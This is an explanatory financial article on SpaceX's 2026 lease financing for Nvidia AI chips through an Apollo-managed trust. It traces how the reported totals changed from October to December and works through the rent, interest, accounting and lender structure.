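# SpaceX's $40 billion financing for Nvidia AI chips (October 2026)

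## What SpaceX announced, and how the deal changed between October and December 2026

In October 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, arranged about $40 billion of financing for Nvidia's AI chips. Musk announced it as debt, but the contract SpaceX signed on 1 December is a lease. An entity managed by an affiliate of Apollo Global Management, an American investment firm, borrows from investors, buys the chips and rents them to SpaceX in batches, each for about five years. In October SpaceX expected to repay about $40 billion of principal. By December the figure had risen to about $43.6 billion, at a rate of about 8.28% a year, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), which compared the company's two filings.

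From SpaceX's side, a lease of this kind differs less from a loan than the word suggests. The rent covers most of the price of the chips, plus interest, and once SpaceX has paid everything it may buy them for a nominal sum. The usual name for this is a finance lease: a purchase in instalments under the legal form of a rental. The owner of a rented office still has a valuable office when the tenant leaves. Here the owner, or lessor, recovers its outlay from the tenant and expects to keep almost nothing. (SpaceX has not yet said how it will record the lease in its accounts, so the label describes how the contract works, not the bookkeeping.)

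### How a rocket company came to need AI chips

SpaceX built its business on rocket launches and Starlink, its satellite internet service. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, which Musk founded to develop AI models and which makes the Grok chatbot. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the purchase as a way to combine its rockets, satellite factories and network with xAI's work on AI, and eventually to put AI computing satellites into orbit.

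SpaceX's immediate need for chips was on the ground, where xAI already ran large data centres full of graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do many calculations at once, and developers use them to train and run AI models. In a prospectus passage reproduced by Willison (2026), SpaceX described using this capacity for its own models and renting some of it out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026).

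The listing came the same month, in what KSL's *SpaceX seeks $40 billion financing led by Apollo to buy Nvidia chips* described as a record $86 billion share offering. It matters here mostly because a listed American company has to publish quarterly results and report important events in between on a short filing called a Form 8-K. Much of what outsiders know about the terms of the chip deal comes from two of those filings.

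By the autumn, AI was SpaceX's largest business by revenue. The company reported revenue of $14.58 billion for the quarter to 30 September. Of that, $7.56 billion came from the segment that sells computing capacity, Grok and the coding tool Cursor, up from $813 million a year earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceX has raised $40bn in debt*, noted that AI now earns SpaceX more than rocket launches do. AI also earns slightly more than launches and Starlink together.

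*SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes SpaceX as the "in-betweener" of AI spending, between mature companies such as Google and Meta and start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX has substantial businesses outside AI, which most start-ups lack, but it still went to outside lenders to finance a very large chip order.

SpaceX had also previously rented chips that Apollo helped finance. In February 2026 Apollo provided $3.5 billion towards a $5.4 billion purchase of GPUs by Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that leases them to SpaceX for five years, according to State Street's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. The deal SpaceX signed in December has much the same structure but would be more than nine times as large if all the equipment arrives.

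### The plan of 6 October

The first public account, a *Financial Times* report on 6 October, included none of this. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said SpaceX wanted about $10 billion in bank loans and $30 billion in investment-grade debt to buy Nvidia chips. Apollo would lead the deal and help place the debt with a broad range of investors. The bond manager Pimco was among a small group of lenders in talks, and the newspaper's sources expected the transaction to close in 2027. SpaceX, Apollo and Nvidia did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose summary of the report KSL carried, so the only sources for the plan at this stage were unnamed, and the talks were still under way.

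The plan combined loans and bonds. In a loan, a bank or group of banks advances money under a contract with the borrower. A bond (here, "note" means the same thing) divides the debt into standard pieces that investors can buy and usually resell, so a borrower can raise money from many funds and insurers at once. "Investment grade" means a credit rating of BBB- or Baa3 or higher, the range in which rating agencies consider default fairly unlikely. Debt with a lower rating is called high-yield or junk. Many insurers and pension funds buy little or none of it, so the rating matters a lot when a borrower is selling $30 billion of debt.

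Apollo's role also brings in private credit, which means placing loans and other debt directly with funds and insurers instead of selling it on the public bond market. A borrower can negotiate unusual terms this way. In this case the lenders would be relying on rent from chips that Nvidia had not yet delivered, and lenders generally want a higher return for taking that kind of risk.

### Musk's announcement of 25 October

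Around 23 October, press reports described a renegotiation of the pricing. On 24 October, SpaceX signed a binding commitment letter with the Apollo-managed lessor. The next day, Musk wrote on X that "SpaceX closed $40B of debt for GPUs". He credited the company's investment-grade rating and its revenue from Starlink and launches. In the rest of the post, he predicted that some smaller companies that rent out AI computing power would fail.

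In a second post, Musk said the money was for chips arriving in the first two quarters of 2027 and would have little effect on spending in the current quarter. It is therefore separate from the similar amount, $35 billion to $40 billion, that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, had forecast for capital spending in the fourth quarter. Musk also said most of the debt was callable, meaning the borrower may repay it early. He did not name the lenders or give an interest rate.

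SpaceX disclosed the lease in a Form 8-K filed on Monday morning. Reuters' *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (2026) reported that an Apollo affiliate would buy the chips and server hardware and lease them to SpaceX, which would make principal payments totaling about $40 billion. A master lease would serve as the framework contract, with a separate schedule for each batch of equipment. SpaceX expected to sign the master lease before the end of the year and to start the schedules in the first half of 2027, when the chips arrived. The lease would carry a fixed rate, which the parties would set at pricing, before signing, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), a machine-written summary of the filing.

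Calling the financing "closed" was premature, because a financing closes when the parties have signed the final contracts and the money can move. On 25 October SpaceX had a day-old commitment letter but no signed lease or interest rate, and the $44 billion note sale that would pay for the chips was still almost four weeks from pricing. SpaceX's filings fit this reading, since it filed the October notice under "other events" (Item 8.01) and used the heading for a new direct financial obligation or off-balance-sheet arrangement (Item 2.03) only in December.

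Musk's version has some merit, though, because the letter was binding and SpaceX signed the lease less than six weeks later. Miller (2026) reported in *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Leasing Deal with Private Credit Players* that affiliates of BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and KKR had already made financing commitments, and that SpaceX called the deal the largest-ever *committed* GPU financing. The word "committed" accurately described the deal's status that weekend.

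"Debt" is also inexact, since the lessor borrows the money and SpaceX owes rent. This seems the smaller inaccuracy, because the rent consists of principal and interest, and SpaceX has to pay it whether or not the chips earn anything. Musk did not qualify the word "callable", but under the lease as signed, SpaceX can leave early only if it pays the outstanding balance plus a make-whole amount, which compensates lenders for the interest they lose.

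Musk gave no interest rate when he announced the deal on 25 October. On $40 billion, each percentage point costs SpaceX $400 million a year before repayments reduce the balance. Without the rate, nobody could calculate the lenders' yield, which is their annual return on the price they pay for the debt. A note that pays $8 a year yields 8% to an investor who buys it for $100, and a little more to one who buys it for $98. Nor could anyone calculate the spread, the part of the yield above a benchmark, often US government debt of similar length. If five-year government debt returned 4% (a round number for the example), a lender earning the 8.28% that SpaceX eventually agreed to pay would have a spread of 4.28 percentage points. The spread compensates the lender for the risk that SpaceX stops paying, among other things.

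### From pricing to signature

The debt went to investors in the third week of November. On 18 November EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs and Apollo to Lead SpaceX’s Proposed $40.2 Billion Financing* (2026) described a proposed sale of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a particular pool of assets, in this case the GPUs and the rent on them. Two days later Apollo and Goldman Sachs said they had priced about $44 billion of notes, meaning they had settled the terms with buyers. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported that investors had asked for more than was on offer and that the firms had enlarged the sale. Some of the notes are senior and others are subordinated notes, whose holders are paid after senior holders.

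Reported totals from that day differ. *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price as Lenders Reportedly Balk* (Moadel, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, put the package at $40 billion, including $32 billion of bonds, with a premium yield on the largest layer. The $44 billion figure deserves more weight because it comes from the two firms that ran the sale. The premium yield is consistent with the heavy demand, since higher yields tend to attract investors.

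By 27 November, Udinmwen (2026) had reported in *SpaceX turns to Apollo and Goldman Sachs for record Nvidia GPU financing* that a $44 billion deal had "just closed", but SpaceX did not sign the lease until 1 December. It disclosed the terms in a second Form 8-K after the stock market closed on Friday 4 December, this time with a headline figure of $51.3 billion.

Over two months, then, the same transaction appeared in public under at least five different totals. They measure different things:

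| Date (2026) | What existed | Amount | What the amount measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 October | Talks about loans and investment-grade debt | about $40 billion | Money SpaceX hoped to raise | KSL |
| 26 October | Binding commitment letter, rate open | about $40 billion | Principal SpaceX would repay through rent | Reuters |
| 18 November | Proposed asset-backed securities | $40.2 billion | Debt on offer to investors | EconoTimes |
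| 20 November | Priced notes | about $44 billion | Debt investors agreed to buy | Reuters |
| 4 December | Signed master lease | up to about $51.3 billion | Full price of the equipment | Second Order by TKN |
| 4 December | Signed master lease | about $43.6 billion | Part of that price SpaceX repays through rent | Second Order by TKN |

The December lease, worth up to $51.3 billion, appears to be part of the same deal as the November note sale, not new money. Under the signed lease, SpaceX pays 15% of the price of each batch before the lessor buys it, and the lessor finances the other 85%. That 85% share of $51.3 billion is $43.6 billion, close to the size of the November note sale. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) instead called the lease "another large funding channel" and noted that it exceeded the earlier $44 billion.

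The principal therefore rose 9%, from $40 billion in October to $43.6 billion in December. The amount of equipment grew faster. The October filing described no upfront payment, so $40 billion of principal would presumably have bought about $40 billion of equipment. The December ceiling is $11.3 billion higher. On these numbers, the lenders supply about $3.6 billion of that increase and SpaceX pays the other $7.7 billion in cash.

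The reason for the cash payment is less clear. Second Order by TKN interprets it as a sign that the lessor wanted more money sooner than it did in October. That is plausible, because a lender takes less risk financing 85% of a chip's price than financing all of it. But SpaceX may also have used the payment to place a larger order while borrowing only slightly more. The published terms are consistent with both explanations.

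The December totals are also maximums. If the lessor buys less than $51.3 billion of equipment, the upfront payments and the rent fall proportionally.

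## How the chip lease works and what SpaceX pays

Each batch of equipment under the master lease goes through the same steps, on its own dates. The example here is a batch that costs $1 billion, which is a round number and not a reported batch size.

### One batch, from purchase to ownership

Before the lessor buys the equipment, SpaceX pays it 15% of the price, or $150 million, as "initial rent", which works much like the down payment on a car. The lessor adds $850 million raised from investors and buys the equipment, which comes as GPU pods. A pod is a set of racks with chips, networking and related hardware that a data centre installs as one unit. SpaceX has to repay all of the $850 million, known as the batch's financed cost, through rent.

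The schedule starts when the pods reach a data centre of SpaceX's choosing. Reuters reported in October that each lease would run from the day the equipment arrived, and Second Order by TKN likewise takes rent on a batch to begin with its schedule. If Nvidia delivers late, the rent starts late too, but SpaceX still owes the same amount. Delivery is also not the same as use. On these terms, a pod waiting in a hall without power would cost SpaceX rent and earn nothing. (The lease doesn't cover power, buildings or staff, so SpaceX pays for those separately.)

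From then on, SpaceX pays rent every quarter. Each payment has two parts:

- **Principal:** one-nineteenth of the financed cost, or $44.7 million.
- **Interest:** about 8.28% a year on the balance still unpaid, which is 2.07% a quarter. On the full $850 million, that comes to $17.6 million.

The first full payment is therefore about $62 million. Each payment includes the same amount of principal, but the interest falls as the balance shrinks, so each payment is about $0.9 million smaller than the one before, and the final one is just under $46 million. Total interest is between $158 million and $176 million, depending on when in the quarter SpaceX pays. In total, SpaceX pays about $1.16 billion to $1.18 billion for $1 billion of equipment.

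Once SpaceX has made all its payments, it can buy the equipment for a nominal sum. It would have little reason to refuse unless the chips were worth less than the cost of dealing with them. SpaceX therefore gains if the five-year-old GPUs are still valuable, but it will have paid full price even if they are nearly worthless.

The lease also contains customary events of default, which are breaches that allow the lessor to act against SpaceX. In equipment leases, these usually include missed rent, and the lessor can usually demand the remaining balance and take the equipment back.

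### What changed after the October letter

The machine-written summary from secwatch.observer gives the same October terms as Miller's account and a Chinese news report, 每经网's *SpaceX拟与阿波罗达成约400亿美元GPU设备融资租赁协议* (2026). Second Order by TKN took the December figures from SpaceX's second filing, and so did another financial newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors, in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (2026).

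| Term | Commitment letter, 24 October | Signed lease, 1 December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the equipment | No separate figure | Up to about $51.3 billion |
| Principal SpaceX repays through quarterly rent | About $40 billion | About $43.6 billion |
| Initial rent | None | 15% of each batch, up to about $7.7 billion |
| Principal due each quarter | One-twentieth of financed cost | One-nineteenth of financed cost |
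| Length of each schedule | 5 to 5.25 years | About 5 years |
| Interest rate | Fixed, but not yet set | Fixed, about 8.28% on average |

The December version is bigger, but SpaceX's quarterly principal payments on a given pod fell, so Second Order by TKN's description of it as "bigger and faster" needs qualifying. The fraction due each quarter rose from one-twentieth to one-nineteenth, but the December fraction applies to only 85% of the price. For every $100 of equipment, the October terms required $5.00 of principal a quarter (assuming the lessor financed the full price), and the December terms require $4.47.

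SpaceX pays for the equipment sooner under the December terms because of the initial rent. After four quarterly payments, it will have covered about 33% of the equipment's price, compared with the 20% it would have covered under the October terms. After eight, it will have covered 51% instead of 40%. This matters to the lessor mainly because it has the most money at risk early in the lease.

SpaceX also saves some interest by borrowing less per pod. At 8.28%, with payments at the end of each quarter, the October structure would have cost about $21.70 of interest per $100 of equipment, against $17.60 under the signed lease. (This is hypothetical, since the parties had not set a rate in October, and they might have agreed on a different one for a lease without the initial rent.)

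Terms like these are not unusual for chip financing. CoreWeave, which mainly rents out AI computing power, took out a loan in August that covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors. CoreWeave has to fund the other 30% itself, twice SpaceX's share. It repays the loan monthly from February 2027 to July 2031, a period of about four and a half years, which is slightly shorter than SpaceX's nineteen quarters (4.75 years).

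Each schedule in the December terms runs for nineteen quarters, or 4.75 years, but SpaceX gave its length as about five years. SpaceX may just have rounded the figure. Or the parties may have kept the October plan's twenty payments but made the first one much larger and moved it ahead of the purchase, leaving nineteen equal instalments. The published figures fit this second explanation but don't confirm it, and it would have a modest effect on the total interest.

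### The bill with every batch running

If the lessor buys all $51.3 billion of equipment, every schedule starts on the same day, and the average rate of 8.28% applies throughout, SpaceX pays $7.7 billion of initial rent and has $43.6 billion left to repay. It repays one-nineteenth of that principal, or about $2.3 billion, each quarter. Interest for the first quarter is 2.07% of $43.6 billion, or about $0.9 billion. The first full payment is therefore about $3.2 billion, which matches the estimate from Second Order by TKN.

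The total interest depends on when in each quarter SpaceX pays. If it pays at the end, it owes the full balance during the first quarter, eighteen-nineteenths during the second, and so on down to one-nineteenth during the last. Those nineteen fractions add up to exactly 10, so the total is:

2.07% × $43.6 billion × 10 = about $9.0 billion

If SpaceX instead pays at the start of each quarter, the first instalment reduces the balance on day one. The fractions then run from 18/19 to zero and add up to 9, which gives about $8.1 billion. This lower figure fits the October letter, which had rent due in advance. But the twenty-payment reading of the December terms points to the higher figure, because the initial rent would replace the first instalment without reducing the financed cost.

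| Amount, in billions of dollars | Rent at the end of each quarter | Rent at the start of each quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial rent | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Principal over the term | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| Interest for the first quarter | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Interest over the term | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Everything SpaceX pays | 60.3 | 59.4 |

SpaceX would pay roughly $60 billion for $51.3 billion of equipment. Most of the cash goes toward principal. Interest is only 28% of the $3.2 billion due in the first quarter, so a rate one full percentage point lower would have cut that payment by only about $109 million, or 3.4%. Spreading the same principal over six years instead of nineteen quarters would have cut it by about $480 million.

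The schedules won't all start on the same day, since Musk said the chips would arrive over the first two quarters of 2027. If half the equipment arrives on 1 January and half on 1 April, the largest quarterly payment is still close to $3.2 billion. Rent for calendar 2027 is then between $10 billion and $11 billion, depending on when in the quarter SpaceX pays. The initial rent of $7.7 billion is additional, and some of it may fall in late 2026 because SpaceX has to pay it before each purchase. Any delay in deliveries would push part of these costs into 2028.

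The cash cost is thus heaviest at the beginning. By the final quarter, SpaceX would owe about $2.3 billion, almost all of it principal.

### Two separate debts, and whether SpaceX can repay early

SpaceX's lease and the lessor's notes are separate contracts, although the lessor will repay the notes mainly with SpaceX's rent. SpaceX pays an average of 8.28%, but an investor may earn more or less than that because the senior and subordinated notes carry different risks.

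The two contracts may also start at different times. The lessor priced its notes in November, but rent on the first batch starts only when the equipment arrives in 2027. Unless investors provide the money in stages, the lessor will owe interest before it collects any quarterly rent. The reported terms don't show who bears that cost.

Musk's remark that most of the debt was callable could refer to either contract, the notes or the lease. If he meant the notes, the lessor may have the right to repay them early, but SpaceX would benefit only if it could make the lessor do so and pass on the savings. The exit terms of the lease matter more to SpaceX. Second Order by TKN reports that those terms add a make-whole amount to the outstanding balance.

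Companies value the right to repay early mostly because it lets them refinance. If a borrower's credit improves or interest rates fall, it can take out a cheaper loan to pay off the old one. A make-whole payment removes most of that benefit. In a common version, the borrower has to pay the present value of all the remaining payments, discounted at a low rate, such as the yield on government debt plus half a percentage point. A lower discount rate increases the amount the borrower has to pay.

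Suppose SpaceX wants to leave after eight quarterly payments. It has eleven-nineteenths of the principal left to repay, or about $25.2 billion, and it can now borrow elsewhere at 7%. If it could repay the lease at face value, switching would save it about $0.5 billion of interest over the remaining eleven quarters. Now add a make-whole payment with a discount rate of 4.5%. This comes to about $1.4 billion, so SpaceX would lose about $0.9 billion by switching. With this formula, refinancing pays off only if SpaceX can borrow for less than 4.5%, whatever rate it was paying before. (SpaceX's lease may use a different formula. The reported terms don't give one, so these numbers only illustrate how such clauses work.)

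Musk's remark can still be literally true, because debt is callable if the borrower can repay it early on stated terms, and bond investors do use the phrase "make-whole call". The terms may also have changed, since he wrote five weeks before SpaceX signed the lease. Or some of the debt may have had more generous terms. The plan reported on 6 October included $10 billion of bank loans, which borrowers can often repay early at little or no extra cost, but those loans would have been only a quarter of the total.

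SpaceX can use the exit clause to leave the contract, for instance if it wants to own the chips outright before a sale or a restructuring, but the clause would be a poor way to reduce its interest bill. The more natural reading of the remark is that SpaceX could cheaply get out of the deal if it found better financing, but that doesn't fit the lease as reported.

### How the lease reaches the balance sheet

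The heading of SpaceX's December filing mentions off-balance-sheet arrangements, but it also covers ordinary loans and finance leases, so it isn't good evidence that the chip lease will stay off SpaceX's balance sheet.

US accounting rules require companies to put nearly all leases longer than a year on the balance sheet, as either finance leases or operating leases. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests. One is whether the contract contains a purchase option that the user is reasonably certain to exercise, and an option to buy working equipment for a nominal sum almost always qualifies. Another is whether the present value of the payments covers substantially all of the equipment's value. Here the initial rent covers 15% and the quarterly rent covers the other 85%. October reports on the deal also use the term "finance lease". SpaceX has not yet confirmed the treatment,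 but an operating lease would be surprising.

For the $1 billion batch, the entries would look like this. When the equipment arrives, SpaceX records a liability of $850 million for the principal it still has to pay through rent. It also records an asset of $1 billion, which is the same $850 million plus the $150 million it has already paid. With all the equipment in place, the liability is $43.6 billion and the asset $51.3 billion. (This assumes that every schedule starts at once. With staggered deliveries, SpaceX would have repaid some of the early batches before the last one arrived, so the peak would be somewhat lower.)

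A company records a lease when the owner makes the equipment available, not when it signs the contract, so SpaceX's balance sheet for the end of 2026 will probably show little more than any initial rent it has paid by then. A note to the accounts should describe the rest as a commitment. Most of the $43.6 billion would then appear on the balance sheet over the first half of 2027, and a reader who looks only at the year-end debt figure would miss it.

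The effect on profit is more gradual. SpaceX would record interest as it accrues and, because it expects to keep the pods, spread the equipment's cost over its useful life rather than the length of the lease. Cape Fear Advisors noted that CoreWeave uses six years for its technology equipment, up from five before 2023. On $51.3 billion of equipment, annual depreciation would be about $8.6 billion over six years or $10.3 billion over five. The choice of useful life could therefore change SpaceX's annual pre-tax profit by about $1.7 billion, with the same chips and rent.

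A finance lease also changes where the spending appears in SpaceX's cash flow statement. The lessor pays 85% of the price directly, so that share normally wouldn't count as SpaceX's capital spending. SpaceX's later repayments of principal would appear under financing, as repayments of ordinary loans do. SpaceX's capital spending alone will therefore understate its investment in AI.

### The precedent: SpaceX's lease from Valor

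SpaceX already has one large chip lease in its accounts. Its subsidiary CTC Property rents AI hardware from Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm whose fund bought GPUs with Apollo's help in February. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, so SpaceX has to report the lease as a related-party transaction.

The accounting depended on whether a sale had really taken place. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. If the investor takes control of the equipment, the company removes it from its books and records a lease. If the company keeps control, for example because it can buy the equipment back cheaply, the transaction does not count as a sale. The company then has to keep the equipment on its balance sheet and treat the cash it received as a loan.

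The Valor lease failed that test, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explained in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. PwC's auditors also concluded that the transactions "were loans in substance, not leases", according to crypto.news' *SpaceX Related Party Maze Puts Valor and Musk in Creditors Spotlight*, which cited reporting by *Fortune*.

Pau and Weinberg reported in *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* that SpaceX carried the lease as $4.5 billion of debt at the end of 2025. By 30 June 2026 that debt had grown to $13.3 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which took the figure from SpaceX's quarterly report. The crypto.news article gives a figure of around $9 billion, probably from a date in between.

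The same treatment could apply to the new lease if SpaceX controls the chips before the schedules start, for example because it ordered them from Nvidia and then transferred the order to the lessor. The liability would have a different name, but SpaceX would still record the equipment as an asset and owe about the same amount. Credit analysts generally count both kinds of liability as debt.

Valor's lease also gives a rough idea of what SpaceX paid for chip financing before the Apollo deal. SpaceX reported $327 million of interest to related parties for the second quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors divided this by the $13.329 billion owed at the end of the quarter and multiplied by four to get a yearly rate of 9.81%. It concluded that the lease "was priced like high-yield debt", because SpaceX was paying an effective rate of 6.03% on notes it had issued in June.

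The 9.81% figure is calculated correctly, but it is likely a minimum. The balance was growing, so SpaceX probably owed less on average during the quarter than on the last day, and the same interest on a smaller balance means a higher rate. For example, if the balance started the quarter at $9 billion and rose steadily, the rate would be about 11.7%. But 9.81% is a minimum only if all $327 million of interest relates to Valor. If SpaceX owed some of it to another related party, the rate on the Valor lease would be lower.

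Interest also understates how much cash SpaceX pays on such a lease. According to crypto.news, SpaceX's lease payments to Valor entities came to roughly $885 million for 2025, and January and February 2026 added $857 million more. Those sums are gross, and at least one Valor fund has to repay its own lenders out of the rent, so crypto.news's description of the payments as a substantial income stream for Musk's ally is a bit misleading. SpaceX still pays the full amount in cash, and its payments in those two months far exceeded the $327 million of interest it recorded for the entire second quarter.

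Taking 9.81% at face value, the Apollo lease is about 1.5 percentage points cheaper than Valor's terms. On $43.6 billion of financed cost, this saves SpaceX roughly $600 million of interest in the first year.

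## Who lends the money, and what part Nvidia plays

The lessor in SpaceX's deal is Saturn Funding Trust, according to 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November note sale. An Apollo entity manages the trust, but most of the money comes from other firms' clients.

### Why a trust owns the chips

Saturn is a special-purpose entity, meaning a legal entity whose only business is one transaction. Its lenders still depend on SpaceX's ability to pay, but they aren't exposed to losses from other projects.

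According to 财联社, the American credit rating agency KBRA describes Saturn as bankruptcy-remote, so another company's financial trouble should not pull it into bankruptcy. If Apollo failed, for example, its creditors should not be able to take the chips or the rent. The contracts behind such entities usually forbid unrelated borrowing and require an independent trustee or director to approve any bankruptcy filing.

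SpaceX could also have given lenders a claim on the chips by borrowing directly and pledging them as collateral. But a trust makes it easier to divide the debt into layers with different risks, and it lets Apollo and Goldman Sachs sell those layers to investors who may not want SpaceX's ordinary bonds.

财联社 says the deal is also meant to keep the borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and help the company keep its investment-grade rating. The notes are Saturn's debt, but SpaceX will probably still record the lease as a liability of almost the same size, so the benefit to its rating seems small.

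The lease also contains a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which makes SpaceX's duty to pay rent unconditional. If a rack fails, SpaceX has to keep paying while it pursues the manufacturer under whatever warranty it has. Such clauses are common in equipment finance. Saturn's lenders would find it hard to do without one, because the trust's only regular income is the rent.

Each quarter, Saturn collects the rent and pays its lenders, usually after covering its own running costs. According to 财联社, KBRA says the quarterly rent should repay the debt in full. Saturn therefore shouldn't need to sell the chips or find new lenders when the lease ends.

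The split between senior and subordinated debt matters if SpaceX pays less than it owes. Suppose an entity like Saturn owes $80 to senior lenders and $20 to subordinated lenders but can collect only $85. The senior lenders get their full $80, and the subordinated lenders get the remaining $5, a quarter of what they are owed. Subordinated lenders demand a higher return for being repaid second, and because they take losses first, the senior debt is safe enough for more cautious buyers.

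KBRA distinguishes AI hardware debt by its main source of repayment, which can be the cash flow of a ring-fenced project, the performance of leases plus the resale value of the equipment, or a payment obligation from the company that leases the equipment or from a supporter. Saturn's notes depend mainly on the last of these, in the form of SpaceX's obligation to pay.

On 7 October, the day after news of the deal broke, the Cape Fear Advisors newsletter argued that an investment-grade rating on the chip debt could rest on SpaceX's own credit, on the contracts the chips would serve, or on Nvidia's credit as the supplier. The published terms point to SpaceX's own credit. Anthropic's and Google's payments may help SpaceX pay the rent, but SpaceX owes it even if both leave.

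### What investors bought in November

In November Saturn raised about $44 billion, more than the $40 billion planned in early October. It sold $32 billion of bonds in three parts on Thursday 19 November, and also raised money through a syndicated loan, which several lenders share. Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced the total the next day. Bonds make up 73% of it, close to the 75% in the October plan.

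| Layer of Saturn's debt | Size | Share of $44 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A3 notes | about $25.2 billion | 57% |
| Class A2 notes, due in 2031 | $4.37 billion | 10% |
| Remaining part of the bond sale | about $2.4 billion, by subtraction | 6% |
| Everything else, including the syndicated loan | about $12 billion, by subtraction | 27% |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because Apollo and Goldman called the whole $44 billion "senior and subordinated notes", as Reuters reported, and didn't mention a loan. They may have used "notes" loosely, or the lenders may hold their part of the loan as notes. Some press reports give a total of $40 billion, which would leave $8 billion for the loan. The $4 billion difference between the two totals could then be subordinated debt, or just the result of enlarging the sale.

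The split matters to the senior lenders because the subordinated layer absorbs losses before they do. If that layer is $4 billion, Saturn could fail to repay about 9% of its debt before senior lenders lose anything. If the whole $12 billion is subordinated, the figure is 27%. The subordinated debt is probably the part that Hoffman (2026), in *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX’s debt*, expected to cost up to 8.75%.

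Press coverage of the sale did not give a credit rating for each layer. The labels "A2" and "A3" almost certainly just number the classes, though they are also the names of two fairly strong ratings from Moody's, a rating agency. A real A3 rating would be hard to reconcile with a yield more than two percentage points above that of the average American investment-grade bond. However, 财联社 discusses the notes as something investment-grade buyers are still getting used to, which suggests that at least the senior classes have investment-grade ratings.

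There is no sign that Saturn has substantial equity, meaning money from owners who get paid last and can lose everything. The notes raise about $44 billion and SpaceX's initial rent adds $7.7 billion, for a total of $51.7 billion. That is slightly more than the $51.3 billion ceiling on the equipment, so Saturn doesn't need an owner's investment to buy the chips. The extra $0.4 billion may be rounding, or it may pay for fees and early interest. At 8.28%, it would cover about 40 days of interest on the notes.

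Apollo's earlier chip deal with Valor had a different mix of funding. The $3.5 billion of financing that Apollo (2026) announced in January covered 65% of the price. The other $1.9 billion presumably came from investors in Valor's fund. State Street describes Apollo's part as "first-lien", which means Apollo's lenders had the first claim on the chips. They could therefore lose money only if the rent and the value of the chips together fell well short of the original price.

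SpaceX's 15% upfront payment protects Saturn's lenders much as equity does, because the chips start out worth more than the debt. But it's a smaller cushion than the 35% in the Valor deal, so the senior lenders rely more on SpaceX's promise and on the subordinated layer.

### Who arranged the deal and who committed money

Several firms have more than one role, and some of them are spending their clients' money and not their own.

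| Firm | Reported role |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo | Manages the lessor and led the financing with Goldman Sachs |
| Goldman Sachs | Designed the structure and led the financing with Apollo |
| Goldman Sachs Asset Management | Made an early commitment to buy debt |
| BlackRock | Made an early commitment to buy debt |
| KKR | Advises accounts that made an early commitment |
| Pimco | Considered buying a share in early October |

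Miller identified Goldman as the "structuring agent", the bank that works out the layers, the payment terms and the protections for lenders. Goldman's asset management arm is a separate business that invests for clients. The bank wants to complete the sale, while the asset management arm should want the best return for its clients. Having Goldman on both sides is therefore weaker evidence of independent demand than having two unrelated firms would be. Banks have internal barriers to manage this conflict.

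BlackRock, Goldman's investment arm and the accounts that KKR advises served as anchors, which means each promised to buy a large amount of the debt before the general sale. Their promises reduced the risk that SpaceX would order chips and then find no lender. They also made the remaining debt easier for Apollo and Goldman to sell, because smaller investors take some comfort from knowing that large ones have already studied the deal. The announcement did not say how much each anchor promised.

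Pimco declined to comment on the October reports that it might invest, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It is not among the anchors, but it could still have bought notes in the general sale, since the firms named only the anchors.

Apollo also has its own reasons to want the deal. It began as a private equity firm, buying companies with a lot of borrowed money. In *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street’s Turf With $300 Billion of Loans*, Benitez (2026) describes how it moved into lending to large companies, competing with banks such as JPMorgan and Goldman. Benitez dates the breakthrough to early 2022, when Intel's profits were falling and it needed money for a huge factory expansion. By July 2026 Apollo managed more than $1 trillion and was one of the lead lenders on the $49 billion financing for Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery.

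$44 billion is a lot to lend against one tenant's rent, even for a firm of Apollo's size. It would be about 4% of the money Apollo manages, much of which belongs to clients who want other kinds of investment. Working with Goldman gave Apollo access to many more buyers. It also changed the deal somewhat. In October Hoffman called it private credit borrowing, but by late November 财联社 was describing $32 billion of it as publicly sold bonds and the rest as a loan.

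### Why insurers and credit funds want this debt

The basic attraction is a relatively high return on debt that (at least in its senior layers) seems to have an investment-grade rating. Life insurers are natural customers. Someone who buys an annuity gives the insurer a lump sum in return for income later on, and the insurer invests the lump sum in the meantime. If it promises 5% a year and earns 8%, it keeps the difference, minus its costs and any losses. (These are round numbers.)

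Regulators require insurers to hold capital against possible losses, and generally require considerably more for junk than for investment-grade debt. The choice of rating agency is therefore commercially important, and KBRA advertises that investors can use its ratings for regulatory capital. An insurer that buys investment-grade notes yielding more than 8% can earn a return close to that of junk debt while holding only the capital required for investment-grade debt. This is a good bargain unless the notes turn out to be as risky as their yield implies.

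The repayment schedule also helps, because SpaceX repays principal every quarter, so lenders as a group have less at stake each year. An ordinary corporate bond, by contrast, usually repays all of its principal on its last day.

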